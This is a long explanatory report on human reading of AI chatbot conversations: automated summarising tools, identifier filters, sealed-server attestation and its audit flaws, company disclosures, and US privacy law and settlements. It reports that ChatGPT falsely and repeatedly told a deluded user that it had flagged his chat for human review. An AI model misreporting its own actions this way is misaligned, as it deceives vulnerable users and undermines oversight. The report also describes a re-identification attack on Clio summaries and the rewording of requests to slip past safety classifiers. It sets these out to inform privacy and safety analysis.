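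The most serious objection to human review may be that users lose trust, and this is the hardest to measure. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may turn to a chatbot because she can't face telling a person. If she learns that a person may read her messages, she may write less or stop, and ChatGPT will have no chance to calm her down or suggest a helpline. OpenAI seems to have accepted a version of this argument when it decided not to report self-harm cases to the police. The argument also applies to anger, because most people who say they could kill someone are better off saying it to a chatbot than to that person.

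No published figures show how many people stop confiding in a chatbot when they learn about human review, so nobody knows whether this leads to more deaths than the reviewers prevent. Companies still shouldn't hide the practice, because users who learn about it from a newspaper have the same reason to stop confiding and a new reason to distrust the company.

Some users want a person to read their conversation but can't get one to. In 2025 a Canadian named Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had marked the chat for human review. Users in his position can't rely on the chatbot to tell them whether anyone at the company is reading.

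## Can conversations be studied with no person reading them?

Companies have several ways to limit human access to users' conversations. They can have a model summarise conversations in bulk, remove identifying details before a reviewer sees the text, or run the chatbot on servers that their own staff can't look into. Outsiders have tested some of the companies' claims about these methods but must take others on trust.

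### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built its summarising tool, Clio, to find out what people use Claude for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

Suppose the woman with the damp flat had written to Claude. A small model reads her chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private details. Its answer might be "help writing a complaint to a landlord about damp". Software then groups her chat with others that have similar answers, in this case chats about housing disputes. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model then removes any group whose description still contains something private. Anthropic's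 analysts see only what is left, perhaps "Draft letters in disputes with landlords" and the number of such chats. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is less than a Project Lily reviewer earns in an hour.

Anthropic tested the privacy of the results on 5,000 conversations. A model graded the text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the first step, 1.5% scored that low. None of the final descriptions scored below 4. The grader had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but a model may well overlook the same things as the models whose work it grades.

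Clio also has to describe the chats correctly. It put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations into the right category. But to check Clio's summaries of real chats, Anthropic needed people to read some of those chats. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but this applies only to research. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and open flagged chats. This is how they found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, though none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Anthropic also used Clio to find that its classifiers were wrongly flagging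 requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But Clio looks for patterns across many chats. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse, so it would be little help in finding one teenager describing gun violence.

In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the chats. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort chats into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because no one could read the chats. Anthropic staff did read the description of every group of chats before handing over the results, and they edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study.

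Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits and failed to identify anyone, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The closest they came was linking one group of chats to a popular open-source project.

A harsher test, by contrast, found that Clio's summaries can reveal private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical ones, then tried to learn a particular patient's illness from the summaries. An attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom could identify the illness in up to 65% of cases and almost never named the wrong one. The success rate fell as the number of chats grew.

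The attack requires someone to plant conversations in the sample. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because it announces the sampling period only after a study is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Their attack shows that a series of imperfect safeguards can all fail together, which the tests on ordinary chats could not have revealed. They attacked a copy, so the result doesn't show that any Claude user's illness has leaked.

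OpenAI's best-known claim to have studied conversations without researchers reading them is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. The study classified about 1.1 million conversations with a "privacy-preserving automated pipeline", in which software removed identifying details and models then sorted the messages by type. When the researchers used a "clean room", a controlled system that releases only totals, they received results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The HBS AI Institute, one of whose associates co-wrote the study, quotes its main privacy claim: "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages."

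That promise covers the research team, but a summary on the reference site Grounding Page makes the broader claim that no human had access to the messages during the analysis. Even if that were true, OpenAI's other reviewers could have read some of the same chats for safety or training.

Readers of the ChatGPT study, or of Anthropic's research with Clio, have to take several things on trust:

- The company ran the software it described on the chats it described. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because they don't have the chats.
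- Nobody read more of the chats than the company has disclosed while building, testing or repairing the software.
- The filters worked on the raw text. Imperial's specialists could examine only the finished descriptions.
- The same protections apply whenever the company uses the software. Anthropic discloses that they don't, and its privacy test did not cover its internal use of the tool.

### Removing identifiers before people read

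Someone judging whether a letter ChatGPT wrote to a landlord is too harsh has to read the letter, because a summary isn't enough. For that kind of work, the company can only remove personal details from the text first, as OpenAI did for Project Lily with its Privacy Filter.

OpenAI (2026) publicly released a version of the filter in April 2026 and published its test results. The filter marks text in eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace each marked passage with a label. In the tenant's message, the name and address in the first line should disappear.

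On OpenAI's main benchmark, a set of synthetic texts in several languages, the filter caught 98.1% of the identifying text, a measure called recall. OpenAI also reports a score of 97.4% that combines recall with precision, the share of marked text that really was identifying. Recall matters more for the user, because low precision only means that the reviewer sees too many labels.

The filter's recall was much lower, at 79.5%, on a set of medical consultations and legal questions, partly because the set contained unusual kinds of account number. Recall rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the training examples. OpenAI may use a version adapted to ChatGPT conversations, which could perform better than the public one.

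OpenAI also tested the filter on short invented examples in English. Recall was 86% when an explanation came before the personal detail ("This is my home landline number"), 71% when it came after, and 58% when there was none. For addresses, recall was 41% at best. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI gives 95.6% for what appear to be the same examples with the explanation first. The lower figures may count a detail as caught only if the filter also chose the right category, in which case they overstate the leaks.

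Small error rates add up over a conversation. If the filter catches each identifier with probability r, and a chat contains k of them, the chance that it catches them all is r^k, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − r^k. With r at 97% and five identifiers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14%.

| Share of identifiers caught | Leak with 2 identifiers | Leak with 5 | Leak with 10 |
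|---|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 97% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 79.5% | 37% | 68% | 90% |

These figures are approximate. OpenAI measured recall on fragments of words, so the filter can catch half of a surname. The formula also assumes that each miss is independent, but a filter that misses one phone number because of its format will probably miss the next one too. This clustering makes a given chat less likely to leak anything, but a chat that does leak will tend to leak several details.

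As a rough guess, Project Lily's contractors read 1.5 million chats a year. In Anthropic's test, about a tenth of raw conversations could identify someone. If a tenth of the Lily chats contained five identifiers each, contractors would see at least one identifier the filter had missed in about 14,000 chats a year at the filter's best recall in the table, and in about 100,000 at its recall on medical and legal text.

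The risk varies from person to person. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss names that follow regional conventions. In its tests on other languages, recall ranged from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa. OpenAI also warns against treating the filter as an anonymisation guarantee, and advises organisations handling medical, legal or financial text to keep human review as well, so a person would still have to read those conversations.

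Even if the filter caught everything it was designed to remove, the remaining details could still identify someone. Suppose a city has 4,000 primary school teachers, of whom one in ten has asthma and one in fifty is training for a marathon. If these traits are unrelated, about eight teachers have both, and probably only one of them is quarrelling with her landlord about damp. The filter would leave all these details in, because OpenAI designed it to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person.

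Anthropic's privacy test for Clio's results uses a stricter standard from draft European guidelines. Under that standard, nobody should be able to single out one person in the data, match the data with information about that person held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. A full conversation will often fail the first condition even without a name in it. A company could remove details like the asthma and the marathon too, but its reviewers need some of them to judge the reply.

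### Servers that staff can't look into

Messaging services can encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. A chatbot company can't simply do the same, because its model has to read the message to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle alone, in which software can read a request but Apple's staff can't.

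Before sending anything, the phone checks which software the server is running, a step called attestation. Hardware in the server computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that nobody can copy. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log, from which Apple can't remove an entry undetected. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can open it. The server deletes the request after answering. Apple also left out the remote login and general-purpose logging that administrators normally rely on, so its staff can't get in even during a breakdown. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker who controls one server to direct a particular person's requests to it.

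Apple lets outsiders inspect the software, gives them tools to do so and pays them for finding serious flaws. It publishes each version within 90 days of logging it, so phones may trust a version for weeks before outsiders have examined it. If Apple secretly added something to a version, researchers could find it later, and the log would show that Apple had approved that version.

This is a much stronger assurance than a promise in a privacy policy, because a phone can refuse to send data to a server that fails the check. Users still have to trust the hardware and the phone software that does the checking, which Apple also wrote. In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promised the same requirements there, but said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

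Google has a comparable system, Private AI Compute, and hired the security firm NCC Group to examine it. NCC Group (2025) reported "reasonable coverage" of the components it reviewed, with some gaps. According to The Hacker News (2025), the reviewers found that an attacker could in some conditions use the timing of traffic to identify who had sent a request. The flaw concerned users' identities, not the content of their requests. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

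Meta's version, Private Processing, handles AI features in WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the firm's audit before the launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One was that the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the server's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that recorded every message, and the phone's check would still have succeeded. Another would have let an attacker who had broken into a server once reuse that server's proof indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta fixed both. Of the 28 problems, it resolved 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unresolved. NCC Group listed another 21 in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

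If the fingerprint leaves something out, attestation proves less than it seems to, and ordinary users could never have discovered the omission themselves. The audits also go out of date quickly. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes weekly releases of the basic software. Meta makes its programs available to "eligible researchers" but keeps its models and their standing instructions private.

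TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the log in May and found that 30 had not advanced beyond their starting point and ten had never been set up. These findings cast doubt on whether outsiders could have used the log to check that Meta couldn't read anything, though they don't show that it could.

### When no one can read a dangerous chat

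In May 2026 Meta used Private Processing to launch Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI assistant. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". If the system works as designed, nobody at Meta can review a threat or refer it to the police.

Meta relies on the assistant to refuse harmful or illegal requests, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. Classifiers can run inside the sealed system and help block an answer, but Meta designed the system so that the company can't learn their results, even by measuring the traffic to them. If a classifier wrongly flagged the tenant who says she could kill her landlord, no stranger would read her letter, but someone who meant the threat might get a refusal and could then try again.

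Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that what people ask an AI should stay private, but he told the BBC that Meta's design risks leaving nobody accountable for the AI's answers. Meta doesn't save the conversations, and the messages disappear by default. If Allan Brooks had spent his three weeks of delusion in such a chat, a researcher could have studied what the chatbot told him only if he had kept a copy. If someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar had used one, a court could not have ordered Meta to hand over the logs.

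Companies have built partial solutions that differ in how much staff can read. Anthropic shows most of its analysts only summaries and lets a few people open flagged chats, but users must trust staff to keep to those limits. Meta's sealed system lets software block an answer but sends no chat to a reviewer. OpenAI's plan to encrypt chats while keeping a small human team for serious cases would fall between the two.

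Attestation could support this kind of compromise because it proves which program is running. That program could pass flagged chats to reviewers and delete the rest. A phone could check the program before sending anything, so outsiders could test the claim that "people read only flagged conversations". Apple, Google and Meta describe their systems as closed to staff, with no exception for flagged chats.

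An exit for flagged chats would have drawbacks. Because real threats are rare, most of the chats that passed through it would come from harmless people. To let outsiders check what triggers a flag, the company would have to publish its classifier or let auditors examine it. An attacker with a copy could reword a request until it no longer raised a flag.

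## What do AI companies tell users about human review today?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell users of their chatbots that people may read some conversations, though some of these statements are much easier to find than others. All three companies still read some chats from users who have refused to let them train on their conversations. Meta reserves the same right, and Christakis found that other providers do too.

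The table covers personal accounts with the three companies in the second half of 2026.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may read chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated purposes | Abuse and security, support and faults, legal matters, improving models | Improving services, safety, enforcing rules, handling feedback | Enforcing rules, handling feedback, improving models |
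| Outside firms as readers | Yes, without naming them | Yes, without naming them | Not mentioned on its help pages about access |
| Training use | On until the user turns it off | On until the user turns it off, except for audio, live video and shared screens | On until the user turns it off |
| What opting out stops | Training on new chats, and reading them for that purpose | Review of future chats to improve services | Future training on old and new chats |
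| What people may still read | Chats needed for the other three purposes | Chats reviewed for safety, and feedback | Flagged chats, and feedback |
| How long the company keeps chats | No fixed period for content that broke its rules | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Up to 2 years for flagged chats and 5 for training data |
| Where the statement appears | A general help page | The privacy notice, its help page and the app | Help pages, which don't agree with each other |

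### Where a user would look

A ChatGPT user who wants to control what happens to her chats would probably open the settings, where OpenAI labels the relevant switch "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's help page for that switch, *Data controls in ChatGPT*, covers archived chats, exports and advertising but doesn't mention human readers. Neither does the page on model improvement that it refers her to for more detail. As with Amazon's labels in 2019, she could read both pages and learn how to turn training off without learning that the switch also affects whether a contractor may read her chats.

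In its *Europe privacy policy*, OpenAI lists the kinds of vendor that receive personal data. The list includes hosting companies, payment processors and "support and safety services", but not annotation. OpenAI also writes that it prevents misuse by "monitoring any Content", which could mean monitoring by a classifier, a person or both.

Google is the most direct of the three. In its privacy notice, it lists what it uses Gemini data for, then immediately states that human reviewers, including some from outside firms, see some of that data. It also repeats the warning about reviewers that it shows in the app. But its promise to disconnect chats from the user's account covers only chats it sends to outside firms, not those its own employees review.

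Anthropic gives different answers on two of its pages. On its page about protecting personal data, it says employees cannot access conversations by default, with two exceptions. Users may agree to share a conversation when they give feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read conversations to enforce the rules. On its page "Who can view my conversations?", it adds that a small number of staff who work on model training may review the chats of users who allow it.

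The shorter list may be out of date. Until autumn 2025 Anthropic did not train on personal chats by default, so the two exceptions would have covered most cases. A user who reads only that page today would conclude that nobody will open an ordinary chat unless she sends feedback, which may be wrong if her training setting is on.

### OpenAI's four reasons for opening a chat

OpenAI's passage on human access is only a few sentences long, but the four reasons in it cover a lot.

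OpenAI may view users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident. It doesn't state how strong the suspicion must be, so a classifier's flag on an angry remark about a landlord could be enough.

It may also open content for support. Users who write in about an account problem would expect that, but support also covers troubleshooting "issues affecting the product experience", and the wording doesn't require the user to have reported anything. If ChatGPT began cutting letters off halfway, an engineer looking for the cause could open the tenant's letter.

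Legal matters include court orders. The order in the Tumbler Ridge case excluded some of the shooter's conversations, so someone presumably has to separate those from the rest.

The last reason, improving models, covers Project Lily and is the only one that a user can refuse.

OpenAI adds that it trains its authorised staff in security and privacy and logs all access to user content. If the log is complete, OpenAI could tell the tenant whether anyone had opened her letter, when, and for which of the four reasons, but it doesn't mention any way for her to ask.

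The contractors make the claim harder to interpret, because outside firms also store some of the content on their systems. If reviewers work inside OpenAI's software, one log can record everything they open. If a firm holds its own copy, OpenAI's log might show only that it sent the copy, and the firm would have to record who read it. OpenAI doesn't explain which arrangement it uses.

### What continues after an opt-out

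All three companies offer a chat mode that stores less data, which OpenAI and Google call temporary and Anthropic calls incognito. None of them trains on these chats, but people may still be able to read them. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and it makes no exception for temporary chats when it lists its reasons for human access. Anthropic likewise makes no exception for incognito chats when it explains what it may do with flagged conversations. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may train on it if her training setting is on.

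Google clarified its description of temporary chats during 2026. In the 19 May version of its help page, Google wrote that it used these chats to protect itself, its users and the public, but it mentioned human reviewers only for chats held while "Keep Activity" was off. By 10 August, it had added temporary chats to the sentence about human reviewers. Google probably changed only the wording, not the practice, since "protect" already allowed for human review.

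Google keeps temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. But it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and doesn't exempt temporary ones. If the tenant had written her letter in a temporary chat today and a safety reviewer had opened it, Google could apparently keep it until December 2029.

Feedback is another exception, and users who send it can share more than they intend. As on ChatGPT, a thumbs-up on Claude can send the company the whole conversation, which Anthropic may keep for five years. Google collects the most material. When a user with "Keep Activity" off sends feedback, it includes her last 24 hours of chats, any files she uploaded and any content Gemini took from connected apps. If Gemini had looked up the landlord's emails for her that morning, a complaint about the tone of the letter could send those emails to a reviewer too. Google disconnects reviewed feedback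 from the account and keeps it for up to three years. It says people have to read feedback to identify and report problems, and that the law sometimes requires it. This argument is reasonable for a report of dangerous advice but less so for a complaint about tone.

OpenAI has a further exception for people who do security work. Its Trusted Access programme, called Daybreak, gives approved users a version of its models that refuses fewer requests about hacking, so they can find and fix flaws. Individuals can apply for the Daybreak Blue tier, which requires them to verify their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, even if the user has turned training off. The setting still applies to everything else the user does.

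OpenAI's reason is that the content helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. This makes some sense, because a user who has persuaded OpenAI to relax its refusals could do more damage than most. But security researchers also handle unusually sensitive material, such as a client's source code or an unfixed flaw. The exception appears on the help page about settings but not in OpenAI's long overview of Daybreak, which covers who is eligible, which keys to buy and how to switch the programme on. An applicant could read the whole overview and still believe that her opt-out covered everything.

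OpenAI writes on its general page that staff and contractors may access content to improve models "unless you have opted out". On its settings page, it describes two cases, feedback and Daybreak, in which it may train on the content of users who have opted out. It also doesn't explain whether people may read that content for training.

The settings also leave other gaps. ChatGPT's voice mode and the full working environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have a separate training control. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to opt out in each browser. Google's settings don't stop it from processing chats to create anonymised data, which it uses to improve its services.

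Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways a personal chat can become training material. Users can avoid three of them by turning off the training setting, not sending feedback and not joining programmes such as Trusted Tester. They can avoid the fourth, a safety flag, only by guessing what will trigger the classifier.

OpenAI's and Google's opt-outs cover only chats that come after the user opts out. Anthropic also promises not to use her earlier chats in future training, though it won't remove them from training that has already begun. A user who learns about human review only after she has been chatting therefore gains more by opting out of training with Claude than with ChatGPT, although neither company can undo a review that has already happened.

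### Business accounts

Organisations that pay for accounts get stronger promises. If the tenant had typed her letter in her school's ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI would not have trained on it by default.

Google tells customers of Workspace, its package of office software, that their content is "not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside the organisation without permission. Because of the word "otherwise", this could rule out all human review or only review for training, in which case a Google employee could still open a chat to investigate abuse. Google is clearer about feedback, which it may keep for up to 18 months but doesn't use to train the models behind Workspace. In apps such as Gmail and Docs, a user who sends feedback can untick a box to withhold her prompt and the answer. Users of the consumer version who have turned "Keep Activity" off can't withhold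 their last 24 hours of chats when they send feedback.

Some organisations had gone further and bought zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic restricted this in June 2026, when it released the first of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it now keeps these customers' conversations with those models for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a classifier that sees them one at a time may miss the pattern.

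Because stored conversations can be read, Anthropic had to tell these customers who might read them. It says that no employee can read them by default, but that a small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a conversation is flagged. It also says that a "tamper-proof log" records every access. Reviewers can't alter the log, and eligible customers can add their own audit logs. On its help pages for personal accounts, Anthropic describes strict access controls but doesn't mention a log.

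Some businesses objected even to these terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a reversal that followed their objections, less than three months after the rule began. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default. Eligible organisations can use some of the models without retention, but only until Anthropic introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. CX Today also reports that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor business customers for safety without keeping their prompts.

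Large customers have won concessions that personal users have not, probably because they can take their contracts elsewhere. Their employees don't necessarily gain as much privacy, because the employer may be able to read their chats. OpenAI warns in its European policy that the administrators of a business account may access its users' content. A teacher who writes to a chatbot about a health problem and a quarrel at home might prefer that an anonymous contractor read those chats rather than her head teacher.

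### The Stanford comparison

The best-known comparison of AI companies' disclosures, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), is mainly about model training. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, checking each company's documents for a fixed set of points based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. This made the policies comparable, but it could show only what the companies disclosed, not what they did with the data.

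All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information, and four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats. King and colleagues also found that the policies often lacked essential information, which fits the gaps in the companies' descriptions of human review.

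Anthropic had only just joined the other five in training on users' chats by default. In an earlier version of its help page, it wrote that it would not train on personal users' conversations by default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that under the policy of late August 2025, Anthropic would train on chats unless users turned the setting off, whereas before it had done so only if they turned it on. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic then postponed the start from 28 September to 8 October. According to its *Updates to our consumer terms*, the storage period rose to five years for users who allowed training and stayed at 30 days for everyone else.

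Anthropic describes the new default differently in its privacy policy and on its help pages. In the policy, it writes that it may train on chats "unless you opt out", but on the help pages it refers to chats that users "allow" or "choose to allow" it to use. Both descriptions fit a setting that is on by default, but this is clear only from the policy.

The three companies have since kept their defaults and changed some details. OpenAI now tells parents on its model improvement page that they may be able to manage training for a linked teenager's account. That sentence was not there in March 2026. The change partly addresses the Stanford finding about children, but it depends on a parent linking the account and finding the control.

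A comparison by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that Anthropic kept both the default and its exceptions for flagged chats and feedback in the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic also directed personal users to information about the outside firms that help process their data, which it had previously offered only for its commercial products. But it expanded the work those firms may do to include investigating safety issues and breaches of its rules. Anthropic still writes on its help page that only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read a chat to enforce those rules. The two statements conflict if the outside firms supply people who read the chats, but not if they supply software.

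## What does the law require, and what have companies paid?

The omissions on these help pages don't necessarily break the law. American law bans companies from misleading customers about things that matter to them, and European law requires companies to disclose who will receive people's data, but neither has a specific rule about human readers. Several companies have paid to settle cases about human review or accidental recording. They did not admit fault, and the settlements left open how clearly a company must tell users that people may read or hear their conversations.

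### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a practice is deceptive if the company has said, done or left out something that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled.

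Companies that didn't mention their human reviewers mostly made ambiguous statements rather than false ones. Facebook's statement that its "systems automatically process content" was true of the software that transcribed voice messages, but a reasonable user could take it to mean that only software was involved. Under the FTC's test, a company whose claim has two meanings for reasonable consumers is liable if one of them is false. It isn't liable for every odd misreading, and the FTC quotes an older decision that gives the example of the few people who might believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

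Fine print often doesn't fix a misleading headline, because the FTC looks at the overall impression. It wrote that "accurate information in the text may not remedy a false headline", since reasonable people may read only the headline. Meta therefore can't count on a sentence in its terms to correct "designed for privacy, controlled by you". It could argue that the slogan is puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously and that the FTC generally doesn't pursue. That defence is stronger for "designed for privacy" than for "controlled by you", which is a claim about what the wearer can do.

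The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, because a company wouldn't pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about. That presumption would apply to a company that advertised its service as automatic. The FTC also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need the information. Otherwise it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey. The smart speaker survey is evidence of this kind, since owners objected to review by a human about twice as often as to review by a computer. But its 116 participants, recruited online, may be too few to decide a case.

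OpenAI's opt-out page would be harder to challenge as deceptive than Facebook's data policy. OpenAI never claims there that only software handles the chats, and the FTC accepts that leaving out information isn't always deceptive, even if the information would have helped customers. An omission is deceptive if customers need the information to avoid being misled by what the company did say. A challenge would probably focus on the page's description of the process, which doesn't mention that people read chats. OpenAI could reply that it mentions this on its general help page.

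### Ring

The FTC applied its rules to human review in a case against Ring, a home security camera company that Amazon bought in February 2018. Customers used Ring's indoor cameras to monitor bedrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos before September 2017, whether or not their work required it. They could also download the videos until July 2017.

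Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. Ring investigated only after the supervisor noticed that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring had no system that would have detected him, so the FTC thought it highly likely that there were other undiscovered cases.

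The FTC also objected to the review that the company had intended, in which some staff labelled people and objects in customers' videos to train Ring's software. Until December 2017, Ring's terms let it use recordings for "product improvement and development" but did not mention that people would watch them. The FTC called this a "buried half-explanation". Ring then described the practice more fully in its privacy policy, and customers accepted it by ticking a box for all its terms. The FTC did not regard that as real consent either. In early 2018 Ring began limiting this work to videos that users had posted publicly and videos from employees, contractors, and their friends and family who had agreed in writing.

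The FTC's charge of deception concerned Ring's claims that its cameras were secure. It charged the viewing of customers' videos as an unfair practice, which is a separate offence. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC therefore didn't need to find a false statement about human review. Ring's silence still counted against it, because customers couldn't avoid a risk they didn't know about. But the FTC did have to allege substantial injury, which is easier for videos of people undressing than for a chatbot user's request to rewrite a letter. The FTC blurred the two charges in its press release, where it wrote that Ring had deceived customers by failing to restrict access to their videos.

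Ring neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required it to delete the older recordings that its staff had annotated. Ring also had to delete any models or algorithms developed from those recordings, unless its chief executive swore that doing so was technically infeasible. The order bars Ring for 20 years from misrepresenting the extent to which its staff and contractors review customers' recordings, or their reasons for doing so.

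The order also limits when people may watch private recordings. Ring may allow it to meet legal demands, investigate suspected crimes, defend its legal rights, or prevent harm or financial loss. For anything else, including training, it needs the customer's express consent. Ring must ask for this separately from its terms and privacy policy, after a disclosure that is "difficult to miss" and, in an app, unavoidable. It must also log each time someone opens a recording and pay for outside assessments every two years.

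The order binds only Ring, but it shows what the FTC was willing to demand. Like the AI companies, the FTC made review for improvement depend on the customer's choice, but not review for safety. If the same terms applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI could still have a person read a flagged threat. But it could not rely on a training setting that is on by default for consent, because the order requires a clear action by the customer.

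Ring paid $5.8 million. The FTC (2024) sent more than $5.6 million of it to customers in 117,044 payments, an average of about $48.

### Wiretap claims

Users can't sue a company under the FTC Act, so they sue under other laws, including wiretapping laws. California's wiretapping law is popular with plaintiffs because it requires the consent of everyone in a conversation and allows damages of $5,000 for each violation.

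A company isn't wiretapping when it listens to a conversation it is part of, so a restaurant may hear what a customer says when she phones. The dispute is about whether the firm whose software handles the call counts as an outsider. Privacy World (2025) describes two tests that courts have used. Under the extension test, the firm is like a tape recorder that the restaurant has switched on, and it becomes an outsider only if it uses the call for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the firm is an outsider if it could use the call for its own purposes, even if it never does.

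The leading case on the capability test is *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz had called customer service at Verizon, a phone company that used Google's call-centre software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). Goodwin (2025), a law firm, reported that the court let the amended case proceed on 10 February 2025 because Google's software had the "capability" to use the calls for Google's benefit. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Google had used them. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the court rejected all four of Google's defences to this claim.

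Ambriz's complaint is the reverse of the voice assistant cases. According to *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*, callers whom the software transferred to a human agent allegedly believed they were talking only to a person, while the software kept listening.

In August 2025 another judge in the same court applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), the plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow's servers received her name, address and card details when she ordered a pizza from Domino's. She also alleged that ConverseNow used customers' calls to improve its own product. If so, the company might fail the extension test too.

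Both rulings only allowed the plaintiffs to continue their cases. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, questions whether the capability test can survive in federal courts, where a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, also decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court held that a woman whose movements on a pet shop's website had been recorded had not shown such an injury. A plaintiff who can say only that a vendor might have used her call could have the same difficulty. She would have a stronger claim to injury if a stranger had read her medical question.

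Neither test depends on whether a person listened. Software can break California's wiretap law if the company running it is not a party to the conversation, while an employee of a company that is a party can listen legally. The law is a poor fit for Project Lily because ChatGPT users are talking to OpenAI, which makes it a party, and because the contractors read stored chats, whereas the main wiretap provision covers messages in transit. The law fits accidental recordings much better. A couple arguing in their kitchen are not talking to Apple or Google, so the company can't claim to be part of the conversation.

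### What the voice companies paid

Users sued Apple and Google after the 2019 reports, and accidental recording by Siri and Google Assistant was central to the lawsuits. Both companies settled and denied wrongdoing.

| Case | Who brought it | Amount | What customers could receive |
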